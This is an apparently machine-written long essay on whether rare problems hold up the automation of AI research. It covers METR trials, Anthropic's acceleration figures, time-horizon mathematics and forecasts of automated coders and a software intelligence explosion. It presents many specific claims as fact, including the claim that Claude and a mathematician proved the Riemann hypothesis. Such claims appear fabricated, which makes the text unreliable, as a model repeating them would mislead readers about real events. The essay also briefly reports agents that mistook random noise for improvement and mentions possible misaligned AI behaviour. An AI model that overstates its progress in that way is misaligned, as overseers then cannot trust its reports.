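Insurers don't require a licensed person to sign off on language model experiments, so an AI company can automate as much of its own research as its systems can handle. This makes AI research a more direct test than radiology of how much rare problems hold up automation. The result also matters for other fields, because faster AI research could lead sooner to systems that handle rare problems better in those fields.

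### What AI researchers do

O\*NET's job descriptions are too broad to show which parts of AI research a machine can do, so Epoch AI proposed a more detailed list in June 2026. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, based on earlier publications and brainstorming. The "Run" category, for example, has three parts: watching training runs and rescuing those that go wrong, keeping large computer clusters working, and keeping the service stable for users.

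Epoch AI also rates how far current AI automates each task. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 3, it does large chunks of the task under close direction. At 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI admits the ratings are subjective.

The scale doesn't cover how often a task comes up or how soon a mistake becomes visible. Here is a rough guess for four of the tasks.

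| Task | How often it comes up | When a mistake becomes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for an experiment | Every day | Within hours, if there are good tests |
| Monitoring a training run | All the time | At once for a crash, perhaps never for a subtle fault |
| Choosing the next experiment | Every week or so | After weeks or months |
| Deciding whether to scale up a new training method | A few times a year | After an expensive training run |

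The first task is frequent and easy to verify, and the last is neither. But even a frequent task can include rare problems. Training runs routinely stop because a chip has failed. A rarer problem is that some of the test questions have leaked into the training data. The leak raises the scores and makes the run look like a success, so somebody has to be suspicious enough to investigate.

OpenAI's success rates only partly follow this pattern. Its agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring runs but only 25% at writing code that serves models to users. Such code is usually testable, so ease of checking can't be the only factor.

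Some tasks may disappear before anyone automates them. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo on a project's main findings, which AI systems might not need if they could share results in other ways. A company could also redesign its research to avoid some rare problems, as a factory can.

### Why failed attempts may not matter much

Research can tolerate more failures than driving, because one good result can make up for many failed experiments, while one terrible failure on the road can outweigh a million good trips. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 ideas a year, and ten of them each make training 5% more efficient. Together they make it 1.63 times as efficient. If AI agents ran the experiments and botched 30% of them, the laboratory would find only seven of the ten improvements, and training would become 1.41 times as efficient. But if the agents also let it try 3,000 ideas, it would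 find 21 improvements and make training 2.8 times as efficient, so it would progress much faster despite the botched experiments.

This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the first thousand and that there is enough computing power to test them. If only one idea in 1,000 were good, rather than one in 100, the agents would find about two improvements among 3,000 ideas, and the laboratory would have done better without the agents. Choosing promising ideas is hard to learn from practice because each research question is new in some way and it takes a long time to find out whether a choice was right. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where reinforcement learning is hard to apply.

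A single mistake can also affect many experiments. If the program that measures results has a fault, every experiment that uses it is affected, and three months of work may be worthless by the time someone notices. Full-scale training runs are another exception, because testing a training method on a frontier model can take millions of dollars of computing power (METR, 2026). Companies test methods on small models first, but they can't make hundreds of attempts at the final run.

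Still, people could keep making these decisions without slowing research much. If choosing directions and investigating strange results took 5% of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, the speed limit from the previous section would be 20 times the old pace. Rare problems are therefore a much bigger obstacle to fully automating AI research than to speeding it up a lot.

### A race to train a small model

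METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which people start to achieve more than an AI agent working on a research problem without help. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed level of error as fast as possible. The agents started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds.

METR interviewed two frequent contributors to find out what people achieve. Their answers implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and warned that the true cost could be much higher or lower.

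METR then made six long agent runs and spent more than $10,000 on agents and their experiments. In most runs, 70–90% of the cost was computing power for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress, but when METR retested their final programs, neither was faster than the program the model had started with.

The agents had been mistaking random variation for improvement. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so a useless change sometimes looks helpful. If the random variation had a standard deviation of 0.5%, the best of 100 useless changes would look about 1.25% faster, an apparent gain equal to about 20 hours of a person's work. Researchers can tolerate failed attempts only if they can recognise them as failures.

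GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but METR estimates that the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes. The highest expenditure horizon, $3,300, corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3%, which a person would need 21 hours to achieve.

METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only some of the apples. They pick those quickly and cheaply, then have little left to do, while people can go on to the others. Running the agent a second time doesn't double the gain, because it finds mostly the same improvements. Many others seem to remain. By some measures, people have made this kind of training about 700 times as efficient since the original GPT-2, which is equivalent to about 660 successive gains of 1%.

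The improvements the agents missed might be unusual ones they didn't think of, or ordinary ones that were too difficult for them. METR didn't classify the missed improvements, so we can't tell from the experiment how much rarity or difficulty limited the agents.

In some ways the contest is easier than frontier research. METR (2026) looked for a problem with a clear score, regular progress and results that are cheap to check, and says this could make agents seem more useful than they are. It also warns that methods for a model this small may not carry over to one with 100 billion parameters. Some have carried over, such as Muon, a training method first developed for NanoGPT that is now widely used.

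The trial could understate AI's contribution in other ways. METR's software used experiments inefficiently, though METR doubts that this changed the horizons much. The trial also tested agents working alone, and a researcher with an AI assistant might do better than an agent or a researcher alone. The runs came before GPT-6 Astra, and The Decoder, which found the results underwhelming, acknowledges that newer models could produce different ones.

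### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions that have no leaderboard. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

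This agrees with the idea that agents can handle the frequent, checkable parts of research but not the judgement. But there were only two cases, and agents that satisfied the authors half the time would fail both a quarter of the time. The authors had also already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to please as judges.

The models that failed to design a useful evaluation for METR showed a similar weakness. Kinniment and colleagues chose that test for its relevance to AI research. Designing a useful evaluation requires guessing what future models might do wrong, including problems nobody has seen yet.

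### What the companies measure

The companies have far more data than outsiders do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the intern's work and still set the company's priorities. Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

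That detail matters for judging reliability, which counts only successes that needed no human repair. If the agents succeeded on 60% of such tasks and half of those successes needed repair, their reliability would be 30%. A researcher who can correct the agent in two minutes still saves a lot of time, but an agent that needs such corrections isn't ready to work unattended, even on tasks someone has already defined.

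Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Work counted as led by Claude matches level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which a person still supervises. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so if the models misjudge research, that could also distort these figures.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but part of it may come from tasks crossing a threshold. If an agent can do nine of a task's ten steps, a person has to stay closely involved, and the task might count as level 3. Once the agent can do the tenth, the task moves to level 4. Even with a score of 100% at level 4, somebody would still have to catch the unusual faults, so the index could reach its maximum before AI research was fully automated.

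Code is another measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models and found that all of them implied that researchers' total output had more than doubled. A simple version multiplies coding and other work together:

output = (code)^s × (other work)^(1−s)

Here s is the weight of coding. If other work stays the same while code rises eightfold, output is multiplied by 8^s, which is 2 when s is one-third and about 2.8 when s is one-half.

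Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same job, the amount of useful code has risen only fourfold, and the two results fall to 1.6 and 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Claude has checked his mathematics, but no other human has.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an 11-week investigation that looked mainly at whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. This measures the output of research, whereas code and surveys measure its inputs. METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews.

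The best public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to METR's findings, as quoted by thezvi, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges that the current pace is double that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.7 and 1.8 times the old pace.

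The acceleration has other possible explanations. METR accepts that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the gain. METR's finding on training compute doesn't fully answer this point, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

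Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

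The index also mostly leaves out the kinds of problem that might hold up full automation. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. AI agents can also improve performance most easily on such tasks, since they can try many training methods and keep whichever raises the score. Faster AI research might therefore widen the gap between AI's performance on easy-to-verify tasks and its performance on rare problems, at least for a while.

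People still do the most important parts of AI research. METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that AI's autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

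METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Rare problems also might not show up as a bottleneck while people are there to deal with them.

### Did Anthropic's progress really double?

METR's result seems to conflict with what Anthropic had told the public. In August the company reported a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling, and in September it said it had found no sustained doubling. Its September system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

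The numbers are closer than the statements suggest. An estimate of 1.9 is below 2, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August report also gave a central estimate just below 2. The private version called that estimate more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

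METR also had newer data. Its estimate was higher than the 1.7-times speed-up in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three of these, whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic could therefore reasonably have said in September that it saw no *sustained* doubling, but that statement is weak evidence about its current pace.

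The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic said in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the removed evidence.

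### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If each used to contribute half of that growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast as before to double the total while training compute grows at its old rate. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra widens the range to two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

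Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power for experiments, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, which happens sooner when progress is faster. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, though substantially more or less is plausible.

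Anthropic's staff reported a similar number in informal polls. Users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort. METR (2026) had already recommended larger samples and more detailed answer options when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier surveys in May.

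A tenfold multiplier is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own index. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads takes no human time. For researchers to work ten times as fast overall, they would have to do the other 74% 7.4 times as fast. Even doubling their overall speed would require doing it about 1.5 times as fast. A tenfold speedup is still possible if Claude helps enormously with work it doesn't lead, or runs useful experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. But the acceleration may have causes besides labour, in which case Cotra's figure is too high.

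### Shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam draws almost the opposite lesson in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, which compares forecasts with the success rates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published for their internal tasks. OpenAI released rates by task length for January to July 2026, then updated them in November with a new method and a longer series. Google DeepMind published one similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

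Naam puts the 80% time horizon on this work at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, or about six and nine hours. These are broadly in line with the four hours Naam reads off METR's earlier chart.

Naam got the 16 minutes by raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, so the unadjusted gap is even larger. In November, the Russian site iXBT reported in a headline that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of short research tasks by themselves. That rate and the interventions that agents needed on longer tasks also suggest an 80% horizon of minutes rather than hours.

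Part of the gap comes from how people measure task times. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer who is new to the problem. As Naam acknowledges, METR thinks an expert who knows the code could be as much as ten times faster. If the companies' task lengths reflect such experts' speed, a gap of 33 to 41 times could shrink to between three and four times. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the smaller gap would mean a delay of six or seven months, rather than about a year and a half.

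The 80% figure is also a poor guide to what agents can do on longer tasks. The table shows the 50% horizon that corresponds to an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, using the slopes from the MIT survey and METR's tasks.

| Success–duration slope | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| −2 (one model on METR's tasks) | 1.3 hours |
| −1.08 (METR's tasks, all models) | 5 hours |
| −0.27 (job tasks in the MIT survey) | 18 working years |

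The last value is absurd as a description of AI, but agents that fail one in five 16-minute tasks might still finish many tasks that take half a day.

Naam's second claim matters more for forecasts. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters predicted. If he is right, the gap is widening rather than staying a fixed delay.

However, the mix of tasks may have changed. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's researchers choose what to ask their agents. As agents improve, people probably give them messier work, which holds down the success rate. If researchers always handed over tasks they thought had an 80% chance of success, the rate would stay near 80% however good the agents became. OpenAI could check this by giving its old and new models the same internal tasks.

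Naam thinks the companies' tasks are harder because real work is messy. This is plausible, but the published rates don't separate the effect of rare problems from that of vague instructions, missing context or poor tools. His adjustment removes some of these other causes and still leaves a large gap. As he notes, METR and the AI Futures Project had both expected a gap between benchmarks and real work, so they disagree with him mainly about its size and whether it is growing.

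### Can both findings be true?

METR studied Anthropic, including models the company hadn't released, while Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google. The two findings also concern different things, since an unreliable agent can save a lot of time when handing over a task and checking the result are quick. Suppose a task takes a researcher two hours, while giving it to an agent and checking the result takes ten minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task.

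| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 82 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 60% | 58 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 80% | 34 minutes | 3.5 times |
| 95% | 16 minutes | 7.5 times |
| 100% | 10 minutes | 12 times |

An agent whose 80% horizon is far below two hours could therefore still double a researcher's output on two-hour tasks. It only has to succeed 60% of the time, and researchers can limit it to work they can check.

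Cotra's tenfold multiplier is harder to reconcile with Naam's figures, because in this example it would require a success rate of about 98%, far above what the companies report for tasks of that length. Agents could reach it with a lower success rate if they tried things that researchers would never have done themselves, such as running hundreds of small experiments overnight, because the value of that work doesn't depend on how long a person would have taken.

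Rare problems would matter less while researchers check agents' work than they would if agents worked alone. If 2% of tasks contained an unusual fault that agents always missed but researchers caught during the ten-minute check, an agent that otherwise succeeded every time would still make researchers almost ten times as fast. Without researchers, those faults would go uncaught, and if each experiment built on the one before, more than 60% of chains of 50 experiments would contain at least one fault.

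AI companies could measure this by planting unusual faults in recordings of old training runs and counting how many their agents notice. Rare faults that occur naturally might take years to collect in useful numbers, but a company could plant hundreds of different ones in a few weeks and compare its agents with its researchers.

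## What do forecasts of AI transformation assume about rare problems?

Forecasters who turn a trend into a date have to decide how often a system must succeed before it can take over a job. Two rough calculations, one using METR's software tasks and the other the MIT survey of ordinary job tasks, show that this choice alone can move the date by years.

### How the required success rate moves the date

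METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. Putting both numbers into METR's formula gives the slope:

(1/4)^(1/β) = 3.1/16, so β ≈ 0.84

The 99% horizon is then 16 × (1/99)^(1/β) hours, or about four minutes. The 50% horizon is 230 times longer, a difference of nearly eight doublings. If horizons double every four months, models would reach a 99% success rate on tasks of a given length about 31 months after reaching 50%.

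In the MIT survey, the best models' share of usable answers on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to just over 70% in five quarters. In log-odds, this is a rise from 0.41 to 0.85, or about 0.35 a year. At the same pace, the models would reach 99%, or log-odds of 4.6, around 2036.

| Required success rate | Extra wait after 50%, METR's tasks | Date reached, 90-minute job tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 months | early 2027 |
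| 90% | 15 months | mid-2029 |
| 95% | 20 months | mid-2031 |
| 99% | 31 months | early 2036 |
| 99.9% | 47 months | late 2042 |

Both calculations extend a curve far beyond its data, and small changes in the assumptions can shift the results. If Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon was 24 hours, the wait for 99% success grows from 31 months to 39. For the job tasks, the date when models reach 99% success depends on the shape of the curve. If the failure rate keeps halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, the date falls between 2036 and 2039. If the success rate rises in a straight line by 8 points a year, it is 2029.

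A success rate is also an imperfect stand-in for rarity. A 1% failure rate could mean that a system fails at random on 1% of attempts or that it always fails on the same 1% of problems, and retrying helps only in the first case. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that a 50% success rate mostly reflects differences between tasks rather than luck on any one task. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives METR's rule of thumb that a model always fails a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, as GPT-5 did. By that rule, even unlimited retries would raise the success rate only from 50% to about 67%.

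But the tasks a model never solves may be hard without being rare. The MIT survey also left out most rare problems, so a system that scored 99% on it could still fail on many of them.

### From time horizon to automated coder

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an AI company will have an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's original model starts from METR's trend and relates time horizon to effective compute. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that takes and when a leading company will have it, allowing for AI speeding up the research in the meantime.

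Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

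Mythos Preview's time horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes. Reaching a working year, or about 2,000 hours, would take 9.3 doublings. At a steady four months per doubling, that would take 37 months, until around May 2029. Reaching three working years would take only six months longer. Kokotajlo's median is earlier than either date, so it assumes that progress will speed up.

Requiring a one-year horizon allows for real work being harder than METR's tasks, though a year seems long, since few software engineers ever get a single task of that length. Naam's figures for OpenAI and Google imply 80% horizons 33 to 41 times shorter on internal work than on benchmarks. If the factor is 40, a one-year benchmark horizon corresponds to about 50 hours of real work. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated a factor of only two or three and saw no sign that it was growing quickly. With a factor of three, a one-year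 benchmark horizon would correspond to four months of real work.

The AI Futures Project has doubts about this method too. In a later update, it says it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It has therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

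months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. These values give a result of 21 months. The table shows how the result changes with other values from the update.

| Uplift now | Uplift needed | Doubling time | Months to go |
|---|---|---|---|
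| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 21 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 33 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 44 |

The two lowest values for current uplift come from a METR study. METR thinks the study's results were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The faster doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo counters that a constant bias wouldn't affect the growth rate much.

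Uplift reflects rare problems better than a benchmark does, because engineers lose time to whatever goes wrong in their actual work. But today's uplift comes mostly from common tasks, and extrapolating it to 20 assumes that AI will also speed up the less common ones. By the speed-limit formula, an uplift of 20 means AI has removed 95% of the human time. If unusual problems that AI couldn't help with took up 6% of engineers' time, uplift couldn't exceed about 17.

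The full model excludes this possibility. It represents the share of coding tasks that AI can do as an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually can do every task. The project considers it unrealistic that people would stay better at some important coding tasks forever. A separate parameter sets whether automation happens almost all at once or leaves a long tail of coding tasks that AI masters much later. This parameter seems hard to estimate from data now, while people still do the tasks in the tail.

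A third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have. All three methods give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Also, if a tail of rare problems slows progress only near the end, it would not show up in any of the three trends today.

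The later update made the project's dates slightly earlier overall. The project's third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. One of his worries is that poor judgement or misaligned behaviour could hold AI back even as its technical skill grows. Lifland likewise adds time for unknown limitations and data shortages. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down. In October, thezvi wrote in *AI #190* that timelines to recursive self-improvement "keep shrinking".

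### Will horizons grow faster and faster?

Suppose that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, n doublings take

4 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings to a one-year horizon would take 25 months instead of 37, which fits Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months. If each doubling took 20% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings would take under 18 months.

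The case for this kind of acceleration is that long tasks require few skills that medium-length ones don't. A one-hour task may require planning and debugging that a six-minute task doesn't, but someone who can manage a ten-day project already has most of the skills for a 100-day one. If AI systems acquire skills at a steady rate and each doubling of task length requires fewer new ones, each doubling should take less time than the last. It would also be odd for a system that reliably completed ten-year projects to need several more years of development before it could complete 20-year ones.

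Longer tasks contain more steps, so they are more likely to include a rare one. If one step an agent can't do ruins the whole task, the agent has to halve the share of steps it can't do to double its horizon. In the theory of separate skills, with a power of −1.5, each doubling takes four times as many skills and eight times as much data. Developers who increased their resources at a steady exponential rate would therefore get steady doublings, with no acceleration. If resources grew more slowly, so would the horizon. Wiblin expects resource growth to slow around 2030, when the AI industry will already be using so many of the world's chips that it can't keep diverting more from other products.

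Both arguments may be right, because they are about different skills. There may be only a limited number of skills that are useful in any long project, such as planning, tracking progress and noticing mistakes. But a project may also require knowledge that is useful in only one situation, such as how to answer a bankrupt supplier's administrator, and there is no obvious limit to the number of such situations. A general ability to recover from mistakes would reduce the damage from unfamiliar steps, but only when the agent could tell that something had gone wrong.

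Horizons also become harder to define for very long tasks. METR measures how long a task takes the people who succeed at it. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but calling this a seven-year task for mathematicians would be misleading, since many others had failed at it. An AI system that completed half of such tasks might be better than most experts, even though its measured horizon was finite.

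### What a constant risk of failure implies

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has proposed a simpler model, in which an agent faces the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would take. If h is the 50% horizon, then

chance of success on a task of length t = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares an agent's chance of success, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks succeeds on 81% of two-hour tasks. The 50% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, is always 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon and 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. If horizons double every four months, success on tasks of a given length would take 24 months to rise from 50% to 99%.

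But Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at least 5.2 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six for earlier models. Success therefore falls more steeply on short tasks, and less steeply on long ones, than a constant risk implies. This fits the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which finds that the risk of failure falls during a task for nearly all AI models, though less sharply than it does for people. A standard formula for a falling risk is

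chance of success = e^(−(t/τ)^k), with k below 1

where τ sets the scale of the task lengths. Mythos Preview's figures give a k of about 0.69, and the 99% horizon is then about 460 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The wait for 99% becomes 35 months, compared with 31 on METR's curve and 24 with constant risk, so even the choice of formula can move the date by almost a year.

The risk of failure can fall during a task even if agents don't learn as they work. Agents that hit a problem they can't handle tend to fail early, so those still going after several hours are mostly working on tasks that suit them. If this explains the falling risk, a model's failures come mainly from particular tasks, as Greenblatt says, and less from random slips. That improves the prospects for very long projects, since a suitable task stays suitable however long it is. But it also limits reliability, because a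 few unsuitable tasks are enough to keep the success rate below 99%, even among short tasks.

### Greenblatt and Clark on automated research

Greenblatt's forecast depends on distinguishing software that is easy and cheap to check from all other work. In March 2026 he guessed that the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on such software when it needed no new ideas. That was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be about four times. An agent can write tests for the program and revise it until it passes, so the agent can usually recover from bad decisions.

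He saw the same pattern in his own trials. On two huge software projects, agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. On an AI research task that people had already optimised heavily, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing between them. He thinks this kind of judgement is improving considerably more slowly than agents' general abilities. Rare problems often call for judgement, so progress on them may be slower too.

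Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on easily checked software to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to reach only hours or days. A 50% horizon of four working years and a 90% horizon of one working day would differ by a factor of 1,000. For Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, the factor is about 13. A model can therefore succeed at some enormous projects while failing at much smaller ones.

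Mathematics has since followed the same pattern. In late November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic had cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. This would be an astonishing result, but it's weak evidence about problems without a checker like Lean, which verifies every line of a proof.

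Greenblatt forecasts two versions of automated AI research. At "parity", a company would do better to fire everybody who works on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. He gave this a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. Under full automation, firing everyone would slow research by only about 5%, and he gave this about a 26% chance by the end of 2028. People could still be much better than AI at some rare problems at parity, but they would have very little left to do under full automation. Since the two chances are so close, he seems to expect that if parity comes early, AI will handle most of the remaining problems soon afterwards.

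Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more confident. In *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026), he gave a chance of at least 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement. He thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because the field mostly advances when people scale up a working system, fix what breaks and scale up again. His evidence is fast progress on the engineering involved. For example, the top score on a test of reproducing published research rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On another test, agents trained small models to be more useful and scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for human researchers.

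Clark's description of research raises a problem for his forecast, because what breaks at a new scale may never have broken before and so may be missing from both the training data and the benchmarks he cites. However, his milestone only requires a system that could plausibly build a successor. One success after several failures might be enough for that, but a company that relied on AI for all its research would need the AI to succeed regularly.

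### What each forecast asks of the long tail

Forecasts of economic transformation usually cover more kinds of work than forecasts about AI companies. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

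This definition covers the rare problems in every office job, including jobs for which nobody has built practice tasks. But it doesn't require perfection, because the professionals in the comparison also mishandle problems they have never seen before.

The MIT trend is far less demanding. If the failure rate on 90-minute tasks keeps halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, the best models will give usable answers to about 92% to 94% of them by the end of 2030. That would be an impressive average over common tasks, but performance on rare ones could still be at almost any level.

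| Forecast | Milestone | Date | What people could still do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Research outside coding, and some rare coding problems |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | 30% by end of 2028 | Some rare research problems |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | About 26% by end of 2028 | Work that adds about 5% to the speed |
| Clark | AI able to build its successor alone | At least 60% by end of 2028 | Anything not needed for one successful build |
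| MIT trend | 92–94% usable answers on 90-minute tasks | End of 2030 | Most of the long tail |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Physical work |

So the two dates, which are 20 years apart, are forecasts of different events. Someone could accept Kokotajlo's date for coding and the panel's for AGI if they thought that skill at AI research would transfer poorly to other work. A forecaster who expects automated researchers to solve the remaining problems quickly should put the two dates close together.

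### Would automated research clear the remaining problems?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that automated research could make AI far more capable within months, even without more chips. Once AI systems can do all the research, a company can run many more of them than it has human researchers. These systems make AI software more efficient, which lets the company run even more of them. But improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

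Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. In a simple version of the model,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

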